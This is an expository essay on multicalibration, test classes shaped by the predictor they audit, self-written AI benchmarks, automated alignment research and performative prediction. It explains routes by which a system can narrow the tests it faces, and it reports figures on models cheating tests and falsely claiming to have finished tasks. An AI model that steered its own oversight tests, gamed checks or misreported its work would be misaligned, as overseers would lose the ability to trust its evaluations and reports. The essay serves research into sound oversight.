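# Test classes shaped by the predictor they are meant to test

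## What does it mean for a predictor to pass a class of tests?

Many decisions rest on predicted probabilities, such as the chance that a borrower will repay, that a patient will recover, or that it will rain tomorrow. We can observe whether the borrower repaid or the rain fell, but not the true probability. People therefore check a forecasting system for systematic errors by comparing the average forecast with the average outcome for a particular kind of case. Multicalibration formalizes this practice. A system is multicalibrated when it passes every check in a given collection.

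Suppose a hospital program forecasts each patient's chance of recovery, and reviewers base their checks on its forecasts. They count the recoveries among patients with a forecast near 0.8, then among those near 0.5, and so on down the scale. If younger patients recover far more often than older ones but the program gives both the same forecast, the reviewers miss the difference because they group patients only by forecast. The program passes every check they run, but whether it has a systematic error depends on which checks belong in the class, and here the program's own output determined that.

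The predictor f is the system under oversight. For each case x (a patient and whatever their file contains), it gives a forecast p = f(x). The outcome y, observed later, is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

### Calibration

The basic requirement on forecasts is calibration. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the example that it rains on 60% of the days for which a calibrated predictor forecasts a 60% chance of rain. Formally, for every value v that the predictor uses, the average of the outcome y over the cases with forecast v equals v.

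Calibration is useful to anyone who has to act on the forecast. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9, so someone who knew the true chance of rain would carry an umbrella whenever that chance was at least 0.1. Someone who has only a calibrated predictor's forecast does best by applying the same threshold to the forecast.

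But calibration is a weak requirement, since a predictor that gives the overall average for every case is perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. A predictor can also be calibrated over a whole population but badly wrong for patients with a particular medical history, as long as its errors on other patients cancel those out.

Calibration can also be written as a class of tests. Let b be any function of the forecast p alone, with values between -1 and 1, and take the average of b(p)(y - p), where y is the outcome. For a calibrated predictor this average is zero for every b, because the errors y - p cancel at each forecast value. For other predictors, Gopalan and Hu show that the largest average any b can produce equals the expected calibration error, a standard measure that averages the gap between forecast and outcome rate over all the forecasts made. The b that produces it is +1 where the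 forecasts are too low and -1 where they are too high.

### From one test to a class

A test in the general sense is a function c(x, p), again with values between -1 and 1, that may depend on the case as well as on the forecast. One can think of its value as a weight. A weight of 0 leaves the case out, +1 counts the error y - p as it stands, and -1 counts it with the sign reversed. The predictor passes a class of tests C, up to a tolerance e, if

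|E[c(x, p)(y - p)]| ≤ e for every c in C,

where E is the average over cases and their outcomes. To check calibration among patients over 70, for instance, the class would hold one test for each narrow band of forecasts, equal to 1 when the patient is over 70 and the forecast lies in the band, and 0 otherwise.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced multicalibration as a fairness requirement in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). Their definition requires approximate calibration within each set in a collection of sets of individuals, which may overlap. The version with weights came later. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) pairs a class of functions of the case with a class of weights on the forecast, and *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) lets a single weight depend on both the case and the forecast, which matches the formula above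 except in details.

The two wordings treat small groups differently. The formula averages over everybody, so if a group makes up 2% of the cases and its forecasts are all 0.3 too low, it contributes only 0.006, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure the error relative to the size of the group. They wanted to rule out a predictor that spreads its forecasts over so many distinct values, each with a handful of individuals, that no single error weighs much against the whole population. Anyone who uses the averaged form has to set e with the smallest group of interest in mind.

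### Two groups with different rates

Suppose the patients fall into two groups of equal size. In the first, 70% recover, and in the second, 30% do. The predictor gives 0.5 for everyone.

The constant test, c = 1 for all cases, compares the average forecast with the overall outcome rate. The first group contributes 0.5 × 0.2 and the second 0.5 × (-0.2), so the average is 0 and the predictor passes. The test that equals 1 on the first group and 0 on the second gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the predictor fails at any tolerance below 0.1. At such a tolerance, whether the same predictor passes depends on whether C includes the test for the first group.

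Two other predictors are useful comparisons. One separates the groups but understates the difference between them, with forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other gives the true rates.

| Forecasts for the two groups | Constant test | Test for the first group | Largest error on tests of the forecast alone | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
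| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

The timid predictor is closer to the truth than the flat one, both in mean squared error and on the test for the first group. But the hospital reviewers from the opening, who sort cases only by forecast, will find fault with the timid predictor, because 70% of the patients it puts at 0.6 recover. They will find nothing wrong with the flat one. Their checks test only plain calibration. A predictor can pass that test while ignoring a real difference between groups, but it fails if it separates the groups and gives them the wrong probabilities.

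Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a starker case of the same kind, in which half of a group is certain to have the outcome, the other half is certain not to, and the predictor gives everyone 1/2. They call this arguably discriminatory if the better half was "identifiable in advance". The condition is needed because an auditor who has seen the outcomes can always find a set of people who did better than their forecasts. The learning algorithm may have neglected these people, or they may have been lucky. So a test may depend on x and p but never on y, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues ask for accuracy only on sets that somebody could have picked out efficiently from the data at hand.

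Their paper also contains a procedure for building a predictor that passes. The simplest version starts with a forecast of 1/2 for everyone. It finds a set in the class where the average forecast is off by more than the tolerance, shifts all the forecasts in that set by the gap, and repeats until no such set remains. Every shift brings the forecasts closer to the true probabilities in squared distance, so the number of shifts has a limit that does not depend on how many sets there are. In the two-group example, if the class contains both groups, the procedure shifts one group's forecasts up to 0.7 and the other's down to 0.3, then stops. If the class contains only the constant test, the procedure stops immediately, with every forecast still at 0.5.

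The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so a class can be very large. It cannot include every subpopulation, though, so somebody has to choose which sets to include. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that accuracy on every subpopulation would essentially require perfect predictions, which are impossible to learn from a small sample.

### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

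Another definition sounds quite different and turns out to be the same condition. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, imagine a medical board that audits a program for forecasting five-year survival. The board receives patient files. Either the files contain what actually happened, or they contain made-up outcomes, each from the flip of a coin weighted by the program's forecast for that patient. If no procedure in some class, which the authors call distinguishers, accepts real files noticeably more or less often than simulated ones, the predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability for that class. (In the version that matches multicalibration the file also shows the forecast; other versions grant less access to the predictor, or more.)

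For outcomes that are 0 or 1, a few lines of algebra connect this to the tests. Write A(x, p, y) for the probability that a distinguisher accepts a file with case x, forecast p and outcome y. Since y takes only two values,

A(x, p, y) = A(x, p, 0) + y · [A(x, p, 1) - A(x, p, 0)].

We write c(x, p) for the bracket. It lies between -1 and 1 and measures how much the outcome affects the distinguisher's decision on that file. On real files the acceptance rate is E[A(x, p, 0)] + E[c(x, p) y]. On simulated files the outcome has mean p for each case, so the rate is E[A(x, p, 0)] + E[c(x, p) p]. The difference is E[c(x, p)(y - p)], the quantity that a test bounds. Conversely, any such c comes from some distinguisher. Where c is positive, the distinguisher accepts files with outcome 1 with probability c and rejects those with outcome 0. Where c is negative, it accepts files with outcome 0 with probability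 -c and rejects those with outcome 1.

Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, prove this identity and its converse for distinguishers that take only the case and the outcome. Their lemma needs only a small extension to cover distinguishers that also take the forecast, because p is a function of x once the predictor is fixed. Dwork and colleagues prove a different equivalence, between their definition and the original within-group form of multicalibration, in which the class and the tolerance both change somewhat from one definition to the other.

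In the two-group example, one distinguisher accepts a file when the patient belongs to the first group and recovered. It accepts 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of real files and 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of simulated ones. The gap is 0.1, as before.

A pass implies little about the truth. Dwork and colleagues consider a world in which half the population is certain to have the outcome and half is certain not to, but no efficient procedure can tell which half anyone is in. A forecast of 1/2 for everyone is then wrong for every person, yet it is the best that anyone with limited computing power can do. If the two halves had different postcodes, it would be negligent to issue the same forecasts, because the postcodes would identify who was in each half. A pass means that no test in the class C can refute the forecasts as a model of the outcomes, so how much it shows depends on which tests C contains.

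### Batch and online

The average E has to run over something, and the literature has two settings for this.

Everything above is in the batch setting, where cases and outcomes come from one fixed distribution. The learner uses a sample to produce a predictor, and the guarantee applies to future cases from the same distribution.

In the online setting, cases arrive one at a time and need not come from any distribution. *Online Multivalid Learning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) motivates this setting with doctors who must forecast the course of an infectious disease early in a pandemic, while the mix of patients and the treatments keep changing. The paper models this as a game. In each round, an adversary who knows the whole history so far chooses how the next case and outcome will be generated. The learner sees the case and picks a forecast, possibly at random, and then the outcome is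 revealed. After T rounds, one computes the same average as before over those rounds, and the guarantee must hold against every adversary.

To show that a learner can do this, we first suppose that it knows how the adversary will generate the next outcome. It could then forecast the true mean, and the running total of errors would hardly grow. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, lets us swap the order of play. If the learner has a good reply to every known strategy of the adversary, then it has a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of them, and it doesn't need to know anything about medicine. The strategy must be randomised because an adversary who could work out the forecast beforehand would choose outcome 0 whenever the forecast was at least 0.5 and outcome 1 otherwise, so every forecast would be off by at least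 0.5.

Gupta and colleagues measure the worst error for any one group and any one band of forecasts. For a collection of groups G, they reach an error of roughly √(log|G| / T) after T rounds. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the sum of the errors over all forecast values. By this measure, the total error must grow about as fast as T^(2/3) in the worst case, which matches the best known algorithms up to logarithmic factors. For plain calibration, the total error can grow slightly more slowly.

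Three tests are enough to force the gap. One is active when the forecast is well above the true rate, one when it is well below, and one when it is close. All three depend on the forecast as well as the case. A fixed number of yes-or-no groups that depend on the case alone cannot force the gap, because the learner can run a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of groups.

That paper calls such tests prediction-dependent. The term can be confusing, because the tests' inputs vary with the predictor but the class of tests does not. For example, "active when the forecast exceeds the true rate by a given margin" is the same rule for every predictor.

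### What could depend on the predictor

All of these definitions fix C before asking whether a predictor passes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues refer to a "specified collection" of subsets, which their procedure takes as an input. Hu and colleagues call the class of distinguishers "predetermined". In the game that Gupta and colleagues analyse, the adversary controls the cases and the outcomes but not the collection of groups, which is fixed beforehand. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) still fixes the class in advance.

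Dwork and colleagues come closest to a moving class. They discuss restarting the procedure from the old predictor when better data about individuals become available and the distinguishers grow stronger, then correcting the predictor until it passes again. But the new class keeps all the old distinguishing power, and the predictor has no part in choosing the additions, which come from new measurements of people.

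In real oversight, several things might vary with the predictor, and it is easy to run them together.

The outcomes might depend on the predictor. If doctors give extra care to patients with low forecasts, the recovery rates of 0.7 and 0.3 depend partly on which program the hospital installed. A different program can then change the distribution used to compute E, even though the tests stay the same.

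The choice of a test from a fixed class might depend on the predictor. For example, reviewers could write down a thousand tests, look at the predictor's forecasts, and run the test that seems most likely to expose a fault. This is harmless under the definition, because the bound holds for all thousand tests at once, including the one they pick. Problems can arise when reviewers estimate the averages from a limited sample.

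A test class is exogenous if it would be the same whatever the predictor did, and endogenous if it depends on the predictor it is applied to. Suppose the hospital's reviewers set a tolerance of 0.02 and start with the constant test, adding a test for a group only when the program's average forecast for that group stands out from the rest. They add nothing for the flat program, which passes with an error of 0. They add a test for each group for the program that gives 0.6 and 0.4, which fails with an error of 0.05. Each verdict is correct for the class used, but together they rank the worse program above the better one. If the reviewers had chosen the group tests before seeing either program, both would have failed, the flat one by the wider margin.

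## How can a predictor influence which tests it faces?

Overseers build tests out of what they know, and part of what they know comes from the system they are testing. Let the history, h, be everything the overseers have seen by the time they settle on their tests. It includes past cases with their forecasts and outcomes, and also reports, research papers and advice. A test-building rule B turns a history into a test class:

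C = B(h).

The notation is new here. B stands for the overseers' habits, budget and software, and the people they listen to. Overseers seldom write B down. The test pool U contains every test that B could return for some history.

The hospital reviewers have a pool of three tests: the constant test and one for each of the two groups. They add a group's test only when the program's forecasts distinguish that group from the other.

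A class is endogenous only if a different predictor would lead to a different history and B would respond to the difference. If the reviewers run the same thousand tests whatever they have seen, the class is exogenous, even if the predictor wrote every report they read. It is also exogenous if they chose their tests before the predictor existed. To check whether a class is endogenous, one could give the same overseers two different predictors for the same cases, in separate trials, and compare the tests they build.

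A predictor's influence can improve an endogenous class, as when reviewers add a test each time they catch a mistake. The worry is that a predictor might face fewer or weaker tests for reasons unrelated to better forecasts.

### Four routes

A predictor can influence which tests it faces by advising on which hazards to study. Suppose the hospital's program can also answer questions, and the reviewers ask it where forecasting errors are most likely to harm patients. It answers that the greatest risk is in infections after surgery, so they spend the year on the surgical wards. Even if the advice is sound, the program's forecasts for patients discharged to care homes go untested that year.

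A predictor can also influence its tests by writing them. The reviewers ask the program to write fifty checks, and it defines the fifty groups with the same fields of the patient file that it uses for its forecasts. Every check runs correctly, but none involves a field the program ignores, such as the language a patient speaks at home.

The data can carry the influence too. Suppose the reviewers train a second model to search old records for groups with poor forecasts, but nurses only phone patients after discharge if the program put their chance of recovery below 0.9. The records then contain no outcomes for anyone above 0.9, and the search cannot return a test for those patients. (What overseers lose by fitting tests on such data is a subject of its own.)

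Finally, overseers notice the distinctions a predictor draws. If the program's display sorts patients into "frail" and "robust", the reviewers will probably compare recovery rates between the two groups. They may not think to look at patients who live alone.

Only a system that can produce text or code can advise on tests or write them, and the overseers at least know that they asked it to. A program that outputs only numbers can still affect the data and the distinctions, and the reviewers may never notice.

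### Why no intent is needed

None of this requires a system that represents its overseers or has any aim regarding them. It is enough that some process favours predictors that pass. Write L(f, C) for the largest error that any test in C finds in predictor f. Suppose predictor f faces class C and a rival f' would face C'. The difference between their measured errors splits into two parts:

L(f', C') - L(f, C) = [L(f', C) - L(f, C)] + [L(f', C') - L(f', C)].

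The first bracket compares the two predictors on the same tests. The second holds the rival fixed and changes the tests it faces. This split is only algebra, but a process that selects for low measured error favors a reduction in either bracket equally.

In the hospital example, let f be the program that forecasts 0.6 and 0.4, and f' the one that forecasts 0.5 for everyone. On all three tests, moving from f to f' raises the largest error from 0.05 to 0.1, so the first bracket is +0.05. But f' then no longer faces the two group tests, which lowers its measured error from 0.1 to 0, so the second bracket is -0.1. The sum is -0.05. A hospital that keeps whichever program has the lower measured error will therefore keep f', although nobody designed it to avoid tests.

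Whether training exploits the second bracket depends on when the overseers rebuild their tests. If they build C once and the developer trains against it, all the measured progress falls in the first bracket. If the developer makes ten versions, lets the overseers build tests for each, and releases the version that does best, the choice of version depends on both brackets.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, ran experiments on a closely related problem, in which learners can improve their scores by changing the data they will meet later. For instance, a news recommender can score better by predicting clicks more accurately, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would raise the score, and "hidden" if the learner would not learn the behaviour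 even with unlimited capacity and experience. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive.

In Krueger and colleagues' simplest experiment, a learner predicts two random numbers with mean zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But a prediction above 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step. Such a prediction adds about 0.25 to the learner's expected squared error now but makes its next problem easier. In a second experiment, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns it half a point more immediately but lowers its next reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximise only its immediate reward, so they expected it to defect.

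Ordinary learning algorithms almost always behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed immediate reward to improve their own future conditions. Each learner still updated only on its immediate reward, but those that happened to make their later data easier tended to score well at each comparison, so the procedure copied them.

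Cooperation also persisted without selection among learners. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, was run with no population and kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so cooperation tended to coincide with the good conditions that earlier cooperation had created. The algorithm credited the current move with the reward from those conditions.

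Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training reached high accuracy sooner than ordinary training, and it changed both the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. It caused more change than ordinary training only among learners with accuracy above 60%, and at low accuracy it caused less, which suggests that a trial with weak systems could miss the effect. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier actions, largely fixed the problem in the two small experiments but not in the simulated recommender.

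The researchers built the opportunity into all these environments, so we can't infer from the results how often it arises elsewhere. The scoring method also stayed the same, and only the data changed. For tests, the experiments support the claim that a selection process can find the second bracket without any learner aiming at it, but not that real overseers leave it open. The 2020 learners could affect their conditions only through a switch the researchers provided, whereas AI systems now write evaluations and carry out research, which gives them access to all four routes.

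### Research that misleads without sabotage

Some plans for making advanced AI safe would hand over much of the safety research to AI agents. Each generation would gather evidence on whether the next is "scheming", or pursuing a hidden objective. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

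The paper's argument starts with tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one. If developers train agents on human approval, training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

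In the footnote most relevant to test classes, Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research among the tasks that are hard to supervise, because someone has to judge which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research is broad enough. Given a test and enough outcomes, anyone can compute the average of c(x, p)(y - p) and check whether it is near zero, but overseers cannot use a similar calculation to find which tests are missing from C.

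Human control of the overall agenda doesn't fully solve this. In the early stage the paper describes, people set the targets, but the agents that build test environments and look for bad behaviour still decide many details, including which behaviours to look for. In a later stage, the agents propose research directions and invent the metrics, while people act more like a funding body. A flaw in a metric then carries over into all the research that optimises against it.

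The volume of research can also mislead. In the paper's hypothetical example, ten studies each suggest the next agent is safe but rest on the same unrecognised assumption, so they provide much less evidence than ten independent studies would. The same applies to tests. If ten tests all give weight 0 to patients who live alone, an eleventh that also does so adds no evidence about those patients.

In this plan, the agents mostly test their successors rather than themselves. A successor can influence its own tests only through something it has in common with the agents that build them. This could be shared weights, training data or training processes, which Bowkis and colleagues name as reasons why the errors of AI researchers may be correlated. An older system with different training would have much less in common with the successor.

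Human researchers make undetected errors too, as the paper acknowledges, and physics still discarded the luminiferous aether. The paper argues that science usually corrects itself by trying again, whereas an overoptimistic safety assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anyone finds the mistake. This seems right for the hazards it considers. The argument is weaker for a hospital program, where outcomes keep coming in and a missed group may eventually show up in complaints.

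The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment of its own, but it cites developers' figures on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished. Both figures come from tests the models did not write, and the authors say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They propose a more relevant experiment, in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them.

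### Research topics

The best large-scale evidence on research agendas comes from the natural sciences. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, accepted by *Nature*), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI methods and checked its labels against those of human experts. The model identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

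To measure breadth, they represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then drew batches of papers and measured how wide an area each batch covered. The median for AI papers was 4.63% smaller than for other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

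The likely mechanism resembles the advice route but requires no advice. Hao and colleagues found that scientists tended to adopt AI where data were available, and that a topic's popularity, original impact and funding had almost no relation to adoption. The tools work where data are plentiful, and scientists who use them do well, so research concentrates in those areas. Overseers who use an AI tool to find errors could likewise drift towards hazards with good records.

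But the 4.63% compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole covers a narrower range than it otherwise would. AI papers were 0.75% of the total, so even a large difference could have little effect on the whole. Most of the period also predates language models, and support vector machines and principal component analysis were among the most common methods. None of these tools was itself being studied, so the result shows how a tool might affect what people study, but not whether a system can narrow the tests applied to itself.

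### Language models that write their own tests

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of authorship directly in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, using three language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts for each pair of languages. All three then translated the texts, and the model that had written them scored the translations. The table gives each model's average rank for translations into English from four languages with relatively little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. A lower number is better.

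| Translator | Gemini wrote and scored | GPT wrote and scored | Claude wrote and scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own benchmark, partly because language models tend to prefer their own output when scoring. To isolate the effect of writing the texts, Xu and colleagues replaced each model's scores with those of an independent metric. They measured self-bias as the gap between a model's rank on its own benchmark and its average rank on the other two. Depending on the model, this gap was 0.09 to 0.24 of a rank with independent scoring, compared with 0.26 to 0.55 when the model both wrote the texts and scored the output.

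Writing the texts affects the test because each model has its own writing habits. When a model had to supply a translation along with each text, it wrote texts that were easier to translate. Even without that requirement, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts, although the instructions asked for varied topics and styles. About 22% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition, and the models generally translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did. The prompts did not ask any model to favour itself.

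In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage with seven models that wrote questions in mathematics and language understanding. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models, then compared this ratio on the model's own questions with the ratio on a benchmark written by people. On average, the ratio was higher on the models' own questions by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 60% correct, a difference of 0.103 would equal about six percentage points of accuracy.

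Yuan and colleagues then estimated where the advantage came from. Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of it in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to make the same mistake when answering, so its wrong answer is scored as correct. The choice of questions accounted for 18% in mathematics and 11% in language understanding, and writing style for 15% and 9%. The share due to the choice of questions is less certain because they used another model in place of human annotators to estimate it.

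A test c(x, p) weights the error y - p and cannot change y. A wrong answer key corrupts y, so most of the advantage in this study falls outside the problem of test classes, and an overseer with real outcomes, such as recorded recoveries, would avoid it. The rest comes from the choice and wording of the questions, which does resemble a system shaping its own test class. This effect is smaller, though, and both studies measured it without human reviewers who might have thrown out poor questions. Xu and colleagues also had trouble measuring self-bias in widely used languages, where all three models translated almost perfectly.

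### How much of the research AI systems do

These routes matter more if AI systems do much of the research. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The number comes from a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, "leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share was below 1% in February. None of the measured work reached full autonomy.

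Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The studies of self-written benchmarks give us reason to take that risk seriously, though we can infer little from them about the direction of any error here. A model that favours its own work might exaggerate how much of it there is, or rate a mediocre contribution as more complete than it was.

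The index covers research and development in general, so it doesn't measure how much safety-test design Claude leads. A somewhat closer figure is the share of computing power for AI research that went to safety work. In a sample week in July, it was about 6% overall and 12% for research carried out by AI, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. By this crude measure, safety gets no less attention in AI-led research than in the rest. But computing power is a poor guide to which hazards were studied, and safety research can grow while covering a narrower range of them.

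Outside researchers have since confirmed part of this account. In November 2026, the nonprofit METR estimated from internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the speedup due to AI, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Choosing what to test is among the least well-specified tasks in research, so the estimate is weak evidence about it. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

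Better measurements would help. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the available evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for how far automation has gone and how it affects oversight. Giving the same overseers two different systems and comparing the tests they build would show an endogenous class directly, but none of the studies here did this.

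Anthropic's monitoring figures describe part of a real history h. Mint reports that an automated system reviews the activity of the company's research agents after the fact and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases a week reach a person. If test designers learn about the agents mainly from those 50 cases, they will rarely create tests for kinds of behaviour that the system ranks low.

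## What if predictions change the outcomes but the tests stay fixed?

If extra care helps patients with low forecasts recover, those forecasts will turn out too low. The reviewers' tests will then detect an error that the program helped to cause. Theorists were studying this kind of influence on outcomes long before machine learning.

### Can a public forecast come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that falsify it. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a public forecast can still be correct, and Herbert Simon made a similar argument about election polls the same year.

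Both arguments depend on finding a fixed point. If g(p) is the chance of the outcome once people have heard the forecast p, then the forecast is accurate when g(p) = p. Since g(p) is a probability, g(p) - p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. If g is also continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the chance of the outcome jump, then g(p) - p must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. For several forecasts at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion.

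Suppose that patients at the hospital get less care when their forecasts are optimistic, so a forecast of p leads to a recovery rate of g(p) = 0.9 - 0.5p. If the program forecasts 0.9 for everyone, only 45% recover, but if it forecasts 0.6 for everyone, 60% recover.

The argument doesn't give a forecaster who lacks g a way to find that number. It also fails when g jumps. Suppose a special ward takes every patient with a forecast of 0.5 or less, everyone on the ward recovers, and nobody else does. Then no single forecast matches the recovery rate it produces. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a market economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data. This holds even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

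### Stable and optimal predictors

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their opening example, a bank decides that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They describe such effects with a distribution map, D(f), which gives the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from deploying a predictor f. In ordinary machine learning, D(f) is the same for every f.

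Once D(f) varies, "the best predictor" can mean two things. Write loss(h, D) for the average loss, such as squared error, of predictor h on data from D. Then f is

- performatively stable if loss(f, D(f)) ≤ loss(h, D(f)) for every rival h;
- performatively optimal if loss(f, D(f)) ≤ loss(h, D(h)) for every rival h.

If a hospital installs a stable predictor and retrains it on the records that follow, it gets the same predictor back. To find an optimal predictor, the hospital would have to install each candidate and score it on the outcomes that follow, or predict what those outcomes would be.

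Perdomo and colleagues calculate both for a biased coin, and their formulas apply to the hospital's two groups. Suppose 70% of the first group and 30% of the second recover when the program forecasts 0.5 for everyone. Suppose also that each 0.1 increase or decrease in a group's forecast raises or lowers its recovery rate by 2 percentage points.

| Forecasts for the two groups | Recovery rates that follow | Mean squared error | Error on the test for the first group |
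|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.74 and 0.26 | 0.194 | 0.020 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 (stable) | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.188 | 0 |
| 0.83 and 0.17 (optimal) | 0.77 and 0.23 | 0.183 | 0.033 |

A hospital that starts with forecasts of 0.70 and 0.30 will observe rates of 0.74 and 0.26. If it retrains to match those rates, it will then observe 0.748 and 0.252. Each round reduces the distance to the stable forecasts by a factor of five.

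The optimal predictor exaggerates the recovery rates. Its forecasts push the actual rates further from 0.5, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict and lowers the squared error by more than the exaggeration raises it. Retraining can't find this predictor because its squared error on the records produced under the stable predictor is 0.194, which is higher than the stable predictor's.

The last column follows from the formulas, although Perdomo and colleagues do not discuss test classes. At a tolerance of 0.03, reviewers would pass the stable predictor and reject the optimal one. The reviewers test whether forecasts differ from outcomes, and the optimal predictor's forecasts do, even though it has the lowest squared error.

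The same conflict can arise for an AI system that answers questions. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* models such a system as an oracle whose belief about an event depends on the forecast it announces. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its belief, as long as the report does not change that belief. If it does, the forecast with the best expected score may be one that the oracle does not believe even after announcing it, like the 0.83 above.

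### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upward in the model's parameters at a rate of at least some γ > 0. It must also be smooth, so that its slope changes by at most β per unit change in the parameters or the data. Finally, the distribution map's sensitivity ε, the furthest the distribution can move per unit change in the parameters, must be less than γ/β.

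To see where γ/β comes from, take two models one unit apart. The distributions they produce differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most εβ. Because each loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, the two minima lie at most εβ/γ apart. If that ratio is below 1, which means ε is below γ/β, each round of retraining brings the two models closer together, and they converge to the same point.

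If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In the special ward, everyone recovers when the program forecasts 0, so it retrains to 1. Nobody then recovers, so it retrains to 0, and the cycle never ends. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the same three conditions for retraining to settle.

When predictions influence the data only weakly, stable models are also close to optimal ones. Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one.

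*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the restrictions on D(f) by choosing among several models at random. It uses online algorithms with "no regret", whose average loss comes close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight, whatever the data. If such an algorithm learns from outcomes that its own models influence, a uniform random choice among those models is stable, up to the algorithm's average regret. The result holds however the population responds, even if the models change which cases arise.

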